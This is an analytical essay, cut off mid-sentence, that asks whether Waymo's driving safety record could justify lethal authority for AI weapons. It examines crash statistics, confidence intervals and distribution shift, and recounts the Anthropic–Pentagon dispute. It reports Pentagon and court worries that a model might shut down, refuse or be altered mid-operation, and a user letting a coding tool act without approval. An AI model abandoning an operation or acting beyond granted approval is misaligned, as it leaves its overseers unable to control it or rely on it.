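# Can a measured safety record in one task, such as driving, justify giving AI lethal authority?

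## The argument from safe driving to the use of force

Some people argue from the safety record of driverless cars that we could also trust AI to decide when to use lethal force. A safety record is the number of harmful events relative to the amount of activity in which they could have happened. Driverless cars now have a large one, and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Autonomous weapons can find and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armed forces have had simple ones since the 1980s, and image recognition now lets engineers build ones that search for a particular kind of tank.

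In March 2026, Jordan Schneider compared autonomous drones to self-driving cars in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast. He was interviewing Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons under President Biden. Schneider expected drones to fly further and each operator to control five of them, then fifty. If the drones did better than a sleep-deprived human, he said, "the actual analogy is like Waymo versus a human driver", and he asked what legitimate ethical concerns would be left.

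Horowitz replied that the ethical objections would then be "not that persuasive, frankly", provided that humans stay responsible and accountable for the use of force. He also complained that people mix moral objections with doubts about whether the weapons would work. He had such doubts himself about large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. He said they are not "ready for prime time" in autonomous weapons. By "ready" he meant at least as good as the weapons that militaries already have.

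### Weapons that decide and tools that advise

Horowitz uses the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, after activation, can select and engage (attack) targets without human intervention. A person still switches it on. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun on warships, fits the definition. When too many missiles are coming in, an operator turns on an algorithm that selects the missiles and fires the gun at them. A loitering munition also fits if it flies to an area, uses an image classifier to look for Russian tanks and attacks when it finds one. Some Ukrainian drones can now fly the last kilometre on their own if jamming cuts the pilot's link. Horowitz counts older radar-seeking missiles as only semi-autonomous because a pilot has already judged a radar to be a legitimate target, though nobody can intervene after launch if the radar turns out to be on the roof of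 a school.

Lethal authority is permission for a system to decide on lethal force in a class of cases without a person approving each use. Engineers make a weapon autonomous, but a commander or a government gives it authority and can define the class of cases narrowly or widely. A Phalanx is an autonomous weapon system even with its algorithm off, but it has lethal authority only when the algorithm is on, and then only over incoming threats to the ship. Some lethal authority has therefore existed for decades. People disagree about how far the class of cases may grow, for example whether it may include armed men in a city full of civilians.

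Horowitz's condition is compatible with lethal authority in this sense, because a commander can answer for the decision to send a tank-hunting drone over a certain area while the drone chooses which vehicle to hit.

AI that only advises commanders is a separate matter. Horowitz gives the example of Maven Smart System, a Pentagon dashboard that combines classified and open information about an enemy's forces and may recommend increasingly specific courses of action. He worries about such tools more than about a rogue drone swarm, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an algorithm more than its performance warrants, and partly because the training and procedures that bind soldiers in the field do not necessarily apply to senior leaders. An advisory tool can also gain authority through habit. Schneider described approving one request after another from Claude Code, a programming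 tool that asks before it acts, until he found a setting that let it act without asking. A commander who approved every recommended strike that way would have handed over lethal authority in practice. The argument from driving, however, is about handing over authority openly, as with a driverless taxi, which drives itself instead of advising a driver.

People on all sides use the terms "reliability" and "trustworthiness" loosely. Reliability is the probability that a system does its specified task without failure under stated conditions. Trustworthiness depends on how a system or agent responds to what matters, as well as how often it succeeds. Suppose a sentry has never shot a civilian. Perhaps civilians often came close and the sentry held fire each time, or perhaps none ever came. The record is the same either way, but it is much evidence of what the sentry would do tomorrow only if civilians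 did come close.

### The argument in four premises

Neither Schneider nor Horowitz spelled the argument out. In full it goes like this:

1. AI drivers harm people less often than human drivers do.
2. The record behind that claim is large enough to trust.
3. Driving and using force are alike in the relevant respects, so the driving record is evidence about force.
4. A system that causes less wrongful harm than the people it replaces should get their authority.

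The conclusion is that AI should have lethal authority wherever it would replace soldiers who do worse.

Premises 1 and 2 are about driving, and statistics can settle them. Premise 3 is the relevance assumption that a record in the measured task (driving) is informative about the new task (using force). Premise 4 is a moral claim, which data about cars or weapons could not establish alone.

Premise 3 says that the driving record is evidence about force, but that evidence could be weak. Premise 4 applies only if the record is strong enough to show that an AI system would cause less wrongful harm than soldiers do. Wrongful harm is also harder to measure for weapons than for cars. When a car injures somebody, something has nearly always gone wrong, so a count of injuries is a fair measure of failure. But a weapon that kills may have done exactly what its operators lawfully intended, so a count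 of deaths can include lawful killings as well as mistakes.

One can also accept one half of the argument without the other. A military tester might accept premise 4 but reject premise 3, arguing that only weapons trials provide evidence about weapons. A pacifist or a lawyer might accept the first three premises but deny that making fewer mistakes gives any person or machine a right to kill.

### Four versions of the argument

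People who compare self-driving cars to autonomous weapons can mean at least four different things.

In the same-system version of the argument, the software with the good record is also used in the weapon. Nobody quoted here proposes using Waymo's driving software this way, but the idea is less strange for general-purpose models, since one language model can both summarise intelligence reports and sort possible targets.

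In the same-technology version, the weapon runs different software from the car but of the same kind, such as a neural network trained on camera images, and the driving record is evidence of what that kind of software can do. In the same-developer version, the record is evidence about the people and procedures behind the car, so a company or testing process that produced a safe car can also produce a safe weapon.

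The double-standard version holds that, for consistency, anyone who accepts a machine driver because it does less harm than a human one should accept a machine soldier on the same condition. This version uses the car as a precedent and depends mainly on premise 4. Some philosophers deny that consistency requires accepting the machine soldier. Even if it does, the requirement applies only once someone has shown that the machine soldier does less harm, and nobody can show that from the precedent of driving.

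Schneider holds the double-standard version. His question began with "if the drones are actually better", so he assumed what the first three premises would have to prove and asked only what objection could remain. Horowitz also accepts this version, but adds his condition about human responsibility. He does not accept the same-technology version as a general rule, because he is happy with some algorithms in weapons but thinks language models are unfit for them. He comes closest to the same-developer version when he says that US weapons must go through testing and evaluation, and that commanders whose lives depend on a weapon have every incentive to get it right. But he means the military's own testing of weapons, and he says it is a hard problem to work out how such tests should work for large language models.

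The comparison between self-driving cars and autonomous weapons was already being made in 2018, when the cars had much less of a safety record. *Think Before You Pledge Not to Build Military AI*, an opinion article published in Defense One that July, responded to a pledge by thousands of AI researchers to stay away from lethal autonomous weapons. Its main example was the battle for Mosul, where Iraqi and US forces drove out ISIS with artillery and heavy bombs and all but destroyed the city. The article suggested that a swarm of small drones might instead have searched buildings for rooms that held armed men and no women or children, and attacked those rooms with charges about as strong as a large grenade. It argued that such weapons, like self-driving cars, should be judged on "their net value", which is again the double-standard version of the argument. The article also made a same-technology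 claim, but about failure. It said that a drone will one day attack the wrong target for reasons similar to those that send a self-driving car into a wall. If successes carry over from one task to the other because the technology is shared, weaknesses presumably do too.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

While Schneider and Horowitz were talking, Anthropic and the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, were in a real dispute over whether Anthropic's language model, Claude, was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and outside the contract talks Anthropic had received only positive feedback from its government customers on the model's performance. Anthropic's terms for the military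 had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and accept a clause that allowed "all lawful uses".

Claude had a good record at one set of tasks, and its customer wanted permission to use it for any other lawful one. Anthropic denied that this record justified using Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle, and wrote that they "may prove critical for our national defense". He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the systems more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. He also wrote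 that, without proper oversight, nobody can rely on these weapons to exercise the critical judgment that professional troops show every day. A lower failure rate might not resolve this second concern, which is about trustworthiness.

Amodei gave no failure rate in the statement and did not say how reliable a model would need to be, so outsiders cannot tell from it how far short Claude falls. Horowitz still agreed with the company on the substance, because he found it hard to imagine a weapon that ran on a language model passing the Pentagon's own review. He objected to the phrase "fully autonomous weapons", which he thought nobody understands, and to the dispute itself, since as far as he knew the Pentagon had not been asking for such a weapon. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, also said the department had no interest in deploying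 autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI "for all lawful purposes".

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, was less categorical. In an interview reported in SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, he said of autonomous warfare that "someday it'll be real" and that early versions were already appearing. He described a Chinese hypersonic missile that leaves 90 seconds to respond, too little time for a human operator to make out the target by eye, and a laser that shoots down drones over a base full of sleeping soldiers. He said the military was working out procedures for different levels of autonomy according to risk. Anthropic had offered exceptions for cases like the missile, but Michael did not want a list of them because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years.

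His examples are persuasive partly because they are easy ones, in which force is used defensively against a missile in space or a drone over a base. They support lethal authority for a narrow class of cases, but the clause he wanted was limited only by the law. His argument for the clause was really about who decides. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the same point when he told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. Michael also spoke of reliability, but he meant the supplier's. He needed "a reliable, steady partner" who would not "wig out in the middle".

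That second sense of the word became the main issue in the dispute. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He reversed the same-developer version of the argument by inferring the product's danger from the company's conduct in the negotiations.

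Anthropic sued, and the courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That left the government's claim that it could not trust the company, and she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism. At a hearing in July, government lawyers had argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware, ABC News reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The lawyers meant this as a reason to worry about the supplier, but it is at least as good a reason to worry about giving such a model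 lethal authority, whoever supplies it.

A federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view on 25 September, in a separate case about a second designation under a broader law. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote kill switch. The majority answered, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), that the company still shapes each new version through training, and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceptive subversion and did not think it covered a contractor who openly enforces its own terms.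 Neither court ruled on whether a language model can select targets reliably, which was the point Amodei had originally raised.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by then the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and a presidential memo from June required vendors to get the government's approval before disabling or modifying a model that troops depend on. Google, OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms months earlier. In an interview described in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026), Michael said that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion. The full court had not acted on the request by 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels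 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

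## What the driving record shows, and how certain it is

Nearly all the public evidence for premises 1 and 2, that AI drivers do less harm than human ones and that the record is large enough to trust, comes from one company, Waymo. By the end of June 2026, it had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and San Francisco Bay areas. Waymo estimates that it had 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, a difference of 841 crashes. By the same comparison, it had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that killed or seriously injured somebody.

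Premise 1 is about AI drivers in general, but the evidence doesn't support so broad a claim. Tesla and Zoox run much smaller fleets than Waymo. China's Apollo Go had passed 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, but the Chinese government releases no crash data, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Two other American programmes shut down after serious crashes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman about 20 feet. Waymo's record comes from the most successful of the surviving programmes, so a new company's cars could do much worse.

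### How Waymo builds the comparison

The published percentages imply that Waymo's cars were in about 183 injury crashes, against about 1,024 for human drivers. The human figure is an estimate. Waymo's researchers first calculate a human crash rate by dividing the number of crashed vehicles by miles driven, using police crash records and official mileage figures for the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Then they make two corrections. Dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet ones, so they weight the human rate towards the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. They also raise the human injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report even minor crashes to the federal road safety regulator.

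The correction for unreported crashes affects the size of the reduction but not the overall conclusion. Without it, the expected number of human injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction falls from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for serious-injury or airbag crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

The benchmark includes people who drive while drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Researchers can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers alone, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Newer vehicles explain very little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo's cars than for human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

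### A check by outside researchers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers started with the crash reports that driverless-car companies had filed with the federal regulator from mid-2021 to the end of 2024. They removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park, which left 736 crashes. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%, and 64 of those crashes involved a Waymo with no human driver.

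Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The results varied widely by city. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers did, but in San Francisco the difference was only 35%, and in Austin, where they had driven little, they crashed 3% more often.

The two teams' benchmarks differ far more than their conclusions. Waymo expects human drivers to have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS counted 1.49. Waymo's figure is higher partly because it allows for unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense districts. The IIHS team instead handled the reporting problem by excluding Waymo's minor crashes, so its injury rate for Waymo is also lower, at 0.28 per million miles against the company's own 0.67. Both methods give a reduction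 of just over 80%, which is good evidence that neither team got its result by choosing a convenient benchmark.

The check was not wholly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Deciding what a reasonable person would report also requires judgment. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers", but that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

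### What the critics dispute

Six months before that study, the transport writer David Zipper (2026) interviewed researchers who were unconvinced, in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Henry Liu, an engineering professor who leads the University of Michigan's centre for transportation technology, said he had not seen "any unbiased, transparent analysis" of the question. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* put Waymo's serious injuries per mile at about a tenth of the human rate. But one of its interviewees agreed that the work would be more credible if it did not come from Waymo, and added that "no one else has picked up the baton". IIHS has now done its own analysis, though only for the first 50 million miles.

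Liu also complained that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark only partly addresses this, because many other roads are fast too. In the IIHS data, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Removing this effect would require human mileage broken down by speed limit, which nobody has. But slower streets could explain the whole difference in injuries only if the human crash rate on Waymo's streets were less than a fifth of the benchmark.

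Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out to Zipper that robotaxis are empty about half the time. If they carry one passenger the rest of the time, they average half an occupant. A human-driven taxi with the same passengers averages one and a half, because the driver is always on board. A robotaxi that crashed as often and as hard as the taxi would therefore be expected to hurt only a third as many occupants. This objection is fair for the injury figures but weak for the airbag figures, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by the same 82%. Teoh and colleagues also found fewer crashes of all kinds, including those that hurt nobody.

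Another question is which human drivers a robotaxi should have to beat. In 2026 a report from Hunter College and the campaign group Open Plans compared Waymo with New York's professional ride-hail drivers and concluded that Waymo's rate of fatal and serious-injury crashes was 1.5 times theirs. Andrew Miller says that claim is wrong in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (2026). He notes that a single crash in San Francisco in January 2025 makes up a third of the case against Waymo. A Tesla going 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light and killed someone in one of the cars, which then bumped an empty Waymo. If the Waymo figure rests on three crashes, the observed ratio of 1.5 is consistent with a true ratio anywhere from about 0.3 to 4.4. Professional drivers were a reasonable benchmark, but three crashes are too few to tell whether Waymo is better or worse than they are.

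As the San Francisco crash suggests, the totals include many crashes that Waymo's cars did little to cause. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. Another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them, and the blame was mixed or unclear in only four. One crash that Waymo did help to cause would not appear in the company's comparison. A Waymo that was not cleared for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a lane. A driver swerving round it hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The company leaves out crashes like this one, in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records also leave out vehicles that nobody hit. That makes the comparison fair, but it means neither side's total includes the harm a driver does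 by getting in the way without being hit.

### The people who help the cars

Human helpers are also partly responsible for the record. When a Waymo car cannot interpret a situation, it can contact a remote worker, who gives it more information about the scene. The company says these workers do not drive the cars and that a car can reject their guidance. Senator Ed Markey, who questioned self-driving car companies about the practice, said in March 2026 that Waymo had roughly 70 of these workers on duty, about half of them in the Philippines.

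Zipper quotes Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, as arguing that a company cannot call its car safe "without including information on the nature of human babysitting". Waymo answers that the German firm TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance and found that it met industry standards. But an audit of procedures does not show how many crashes the remote helpers prevented, and Waymo's crash comparison does not include that figure either. Federal data do not fill this gap because they do not separate remote advice from remote driving.

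The driving record shows how safe a car is when it can stop and get help from a person. With around 70 people on duty for a fleet of thousands, the cars clearly do most of their driving without help, but they may request it at just the moments when a machine on its own would do worst. This hardly matters to passengers, who get the car and the helpers together. It matters a good deal for an argument about lethal authority, where no person approves each use of force and a drone cannot get help if an enemy has jammed its link.

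### How much three crashes can prove

Some of Waymo's numbers are large and some are tiny, and statisticians use the Poisson model to work out how far to trust each. Suppose crashes happen at a fixed average rate. Multiply the rate by the miles driven to get the expected number of crashes, λ. The actual number will vary by luck, and the probability of seeing exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−λ) λ^k / k!

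where e is about 2.718 and k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1.

In practice, we know k and want to estimate λ. Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark up to the end of March 2026, or 47 fewer. If 47 is 94% of the expected number, human drivers would have had 50 such crashes and Waymo had 3. If λ were 8.8, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be 2.5%, and if λ were 0.6, the chance of seeing three or more would also be 2.5%. The range from 0.6 to 8.8 is the 95% confidence interval. Intervals calculated this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time. Dividing both ends by 50 gives a 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate of about 0.01 to 0.18 times the human rate.

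The June figures imply 3 crashes against 58 expected, so over three more months the expected number rose by eight while Waymo's apparently stayed where it was. The ratio now lies between about 0.01 and 0.15. The same calculation for the other kinds of crash gives:

| Kind of crash | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
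| Any airbag | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Luck alone does not explain Waymo's low count of serious crashes. If its cars were as dangerous as the benchmark, the chance of three or fewer serious crashes when 58 were expected would be less than one in a billion billion. But these intervals account only for chance variation in Waymo's own count. They are calculated as if the benchmark were exact and every crash were classified correctly. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if the police report does, and marks the case "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. With a count of only three, a few reports can change the estimate. Six more serious crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 84%, which is still large.

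The model also makes three assumptions about the world, and all of them are shaky here.

The formula for the confidence interval assumes that crashes are **independent**, meaning that one crash does not make another more likely. Human drivers mostly fail one at a time, but driverless cars that share software can fail together. In December 2023, two Waymos hit the same tow truck within minutes of each other. During a power cut in San Francisco two years later, many Waymos stopped and blocked junctions across the city. If one flaw causes ten crashes, they are not ten separate pieces of evidence, so the true interval is wider than the formula gives.

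The 271 million miles were driven by many versions of the software, so the rate may not have been constant. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that splitting the miles makes it harder to detect any difference. Both points are right, and a company that updates its software often may never collect a large record for any one version.

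**Representative exposure.** The miles in the record should resemble the miles being predicted. Waymo's five areas get hardly any snow. Its cars have also failed in unusual situations, including standing water, which led to a recall that NHTSA (2026), the federal road safety regulator, acknowledged in May.

### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths matter most for the argument about weapons, but the driving record so far provides little evidence about them. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which would mean about 1.1 in 50 million. Under the Poisson formula, the probability of no fatal crashes is e^(−λ). With λ = 1.1, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of the same record.

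If a system drives n miles without a crash, we can be 95% confident, the conventional standard, that its true crash rate is no more than about 3/n per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three. When λ crashes are expected, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ = ln 20, or very nearly 3. Koopman gets the same result in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, where he says it takes about 300 million miles without a death to show that fatal crashes happen at most once every 100 million miles.

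Even if nobody had died in Waymo's 271 million miles, the rule would only give an upper limit of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. Zipper puts the American average at one death per 80 million miles, or 1.25 per 100 million, so this would barely show that Waymo's death rate is below average.

By the time Waymo had driven 127 million miles, its cars had been involved in two fatal crashes, though they were not directly responsible for either. One was the crash at the red light in San Francisco. The other, according to Understanding AI, happened in September 2025, when a motorcycle hit a Waymo from behind as the car was pulling off the road to park, and the impact threw the rider into the path of a second car. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports a third death, in Dallas in August 2026, which was outside the five areas and after the June figures.

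Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, divided Waymo's 127 million miles by its two fatal crashes and got a worse death rate than the average American driver's. But he was comparing Waymo's fatal crashes with a national count of deaths. If two cars collide and one person dies, the national rate counts one death, while both drivers have been in a fatal crash. The IIHS figure is a fairer comparison because it counts by driver. It gives one fatal crash every 45 million miles, and Waymo's one every 64 million looks slightly better. Neither comparison proves much, because with only two crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anything from one every 18 million miles to one every 520 million.

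Waymo agrees that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries. Zipper treats this as a weakness, but the combined count is at least large enough to analyse. There were three serious crashes up to June 2026, including any fatal ones, so there cannot have been many deaths. It is reasonable to guess that a car which so rarely injures people seriously also rarely kills them, but the count of deaths does not yet confirm this.

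The rule of three also partly addresses Koopman's worry about updates. In the three months after March 2026, Waymo seems to have had no serious crashes over roughly 50 million miles, where human drivers would have had about eight. The rule puts the expected number at no more than three, so recent versions of the software were probably well under half as dangerous as human drivers. That mileage is too small to show anything about deaths.

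### Why very low failure rates are so hard to prove

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel before their record proved them safe. Their answer, as quoted by Zipper, was "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles". At the time this suggested that nobody could prove the cars safe by test driving. Waymo has since driven hundreds of millions of miles with paying passengers.

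Estimates of the miles needed vary so widely because they depend on how rare the harm is and how small a difference one wants to detect. The American average is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. A system with half that rate would have to drive about 1.3 billion miles, with about eight deaths, before the upper end of its 95% interval typically fell below the average. A system that was only 20% safer would have to drive nearly 8 billion miles, with 77 deaths. Koopman estimates that clear comparisons will be possible at around 2 billion miles. Injury crashes are hundreds of times more frequent than deaths, and Waymo reduced them by much more than 20%, so far fewer miles were enough to detect the difference.

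For some machines, even billions of miles would be too few to establish safety. Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to log those hours, and the count would have to start again after any change to the software.

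A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than people tend to assume. Suppose we know nothing about the failure rate before testing begins and treat every possible rate as equally likely. After n miles without a failure, the probability of driving another m miles without one is n/(n + m), which is one half when m equals n. On this evidence alone, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. To be nearly certain that a system will run without failure for a long time, we need a much longer failure-free record or some other reason for confidence, such as an understanding of how the system works and how its parts can fail.

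Waymo bases its claim to be safe enough on a safety case rather than on its crash record. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The company says it makes this argument before releasing a new version, and it then uses the crash record to check whether the argument was right.

### From miles to engagements

The rule of three also applies to weapons, with engagements in place of miles. Suppose a government wants 95% confidence that no more than one in 1,000 of a weapon's engagements is wrongful, for example because it attacks a civilian misidentified as a soldier. If the true proportion is p and the engagements are independent, the chance of n engagements without a wrongful one is (1 − p)^n. With p at 1 in 1,000, that chance falls to 5% when n is about 3,000, so the government would need about 3,000 engagements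 without a wrongful one.

Every failure raises the number needed:

| Failures seen | Miles needed to show at most 1 per 100 million | Engagements needed to show at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 million | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 million | 6,300 |
| 3 | 780 million | 7,800 |

The standard of one in 1,000 is arbitrary and not very demanding. A weapon that only just met it would attack the wrong people about 100 times in 100,000 engagements. To show that the failure rate is no more than one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 engagements without a failure.

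The 3,000 engagements have to meet the same assumptions as the 271 million miles. They must be representative, so attacks on tanks in open desert would not count towards a weapon meant to pick out armed men in a city. They must be independent, and 3,000 attacks by one swarm on one afternoon, all with the same software and in the same light, are closer to a single trial. The weapon must stay the same throughout. Someone must also find out whether each attack was wrongful. This can be harder than investigating a road crash, which leaves a damaged car and usually a police report, because a missile may destroy the evidence of who was in the building.

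The 271 million miles driven by Waymo's cars cannot be converted into a number of engagements. The rule of three turns a count of miles into a limit on crashes per mile, but the miles cannot set a limit on wrongful attacks per engagement, because the cars have never decided whom to shoot. Working out how many miles equal one engagement would require knowing how often the same system goes wrong in each task, which would require the very record of engagements that the miles were supposed to replace.

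The risk of driving a mile varies by city. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, more than three times as many. Analysts can adjust for this difference because police have recorded thousands of human crashes in both cities, but they have no such records for comparing a mile of driving with a decision to fire. Using the driving record as evidence about force therefore requires a separate reason to think that the two tasks share whatever makes the cars safe.

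## When conditions change within the same task

A driving safety record may not hold even for driving if conditions change. Waymo's cars built their record on particular streets in particular weather, and it could be a poor guide to how safely they would drive on other streets or in other weather. Engineers call this problem distribution shift, meaning that a system is used in situations that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. A weapon with a good record in open desert would have the same problem when it was first used in a town.

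### Three ways for conditions to change

The situations a system faces can stay the same while their frequency changes. A fleet that moves from quiet suburbs to a city centre meets more cyclists and double-parked vans, but it has met both before.

The right response to a situation can also change. Drivers may turn right at a red light in most of the United States, including Phoenix, but generally not in New York City. They must also stay stopped at a green light if a police officer is holding traffic. In November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars because they did not reliably stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

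Or a situation can appear that the record never sampled. Miles driven in Phoenix cannot show how a car would handle a blizzard.

A company can correct for a new mix with arithmetic, but for a new response or a new situation it needs new evidence.

### Operating conditions

Engineers deal with unfamiliar situations partly by keeping self-driving cars out of them. They design each system to work within set operating conditions, which include limits on roads, weather and speed. Waymo classes its software as Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 car does all the driving without human intervention, but only in restricted areas or conditions.

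Safety data supports claims only about the conditions it covers. For example, Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is not evidence about safety on freeways, because the comparison leaves them out.

Limits on operating conditions protect people only if someone can tell when a car is about to exceed them. In April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo had no software fix ready, so that day it narrowed the operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. A month later it suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and more trouble with floods, SFist (2026) reported.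 The narrower limits were only as good as Waymo's forecasts of where the water would be, just as confining a weapon to an area without civilians depends on the commander's forecast of where civilians will be.

### Reweighting a record

Suppose a fleet has driven 80 million miles on quiet streets with 16 injury crashes, and 20 million miles on busy streets with 20. Its rates are 0.2 crashes per million miles on quiet streets and 1.0 on busy ones, or 0.36 overall. It now moves to a city where 30% of its miles will be on quiet streets and 70% on busy ones. The expected rate there is

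0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 1.0 = 0.76 crashes per million miles.

The rate more than doubles, even though the cars drive as well as before on each kind of street. Waymo similarly weights its human benchmark by district.

Reweighting assumes that the crash rate on each kind of street stays the same. If busy streets have trams in the new city but not in the old one, the figure of 1.0 may be wrong. Analysts can divide streets into finer categories, but each category then has fewer miles of driving data.

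The method fails completely for a situation with no exposure. Suppose that 10% of the miles in the new city will be in snow, and the rest will have the mix above. If r is the crash rate in snow, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.76 + 0.1 × r = 0.684 + 0.1r.

The fleet has never driven in snow, so its lack of crashes there gives no estimate of r. The overall rate is about 0.8 if r is 1 and about 5.7 if r is 50, and the record is equally compatible with both. After just 300,000 miles in snow without a crash, the rule of three would put r at no more than 10 per million miles and the overall rate at no more than about 1.7. Another 100 million miles in sunshine would not narrow the range for r at all.

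### A mathematical limit on the damage

Shai Ben-David, John Blitzer, Koby Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a system can do when conditions change. They considered a rule, h, that sorts cases into two classes, such as "stay" and "go", and showed that

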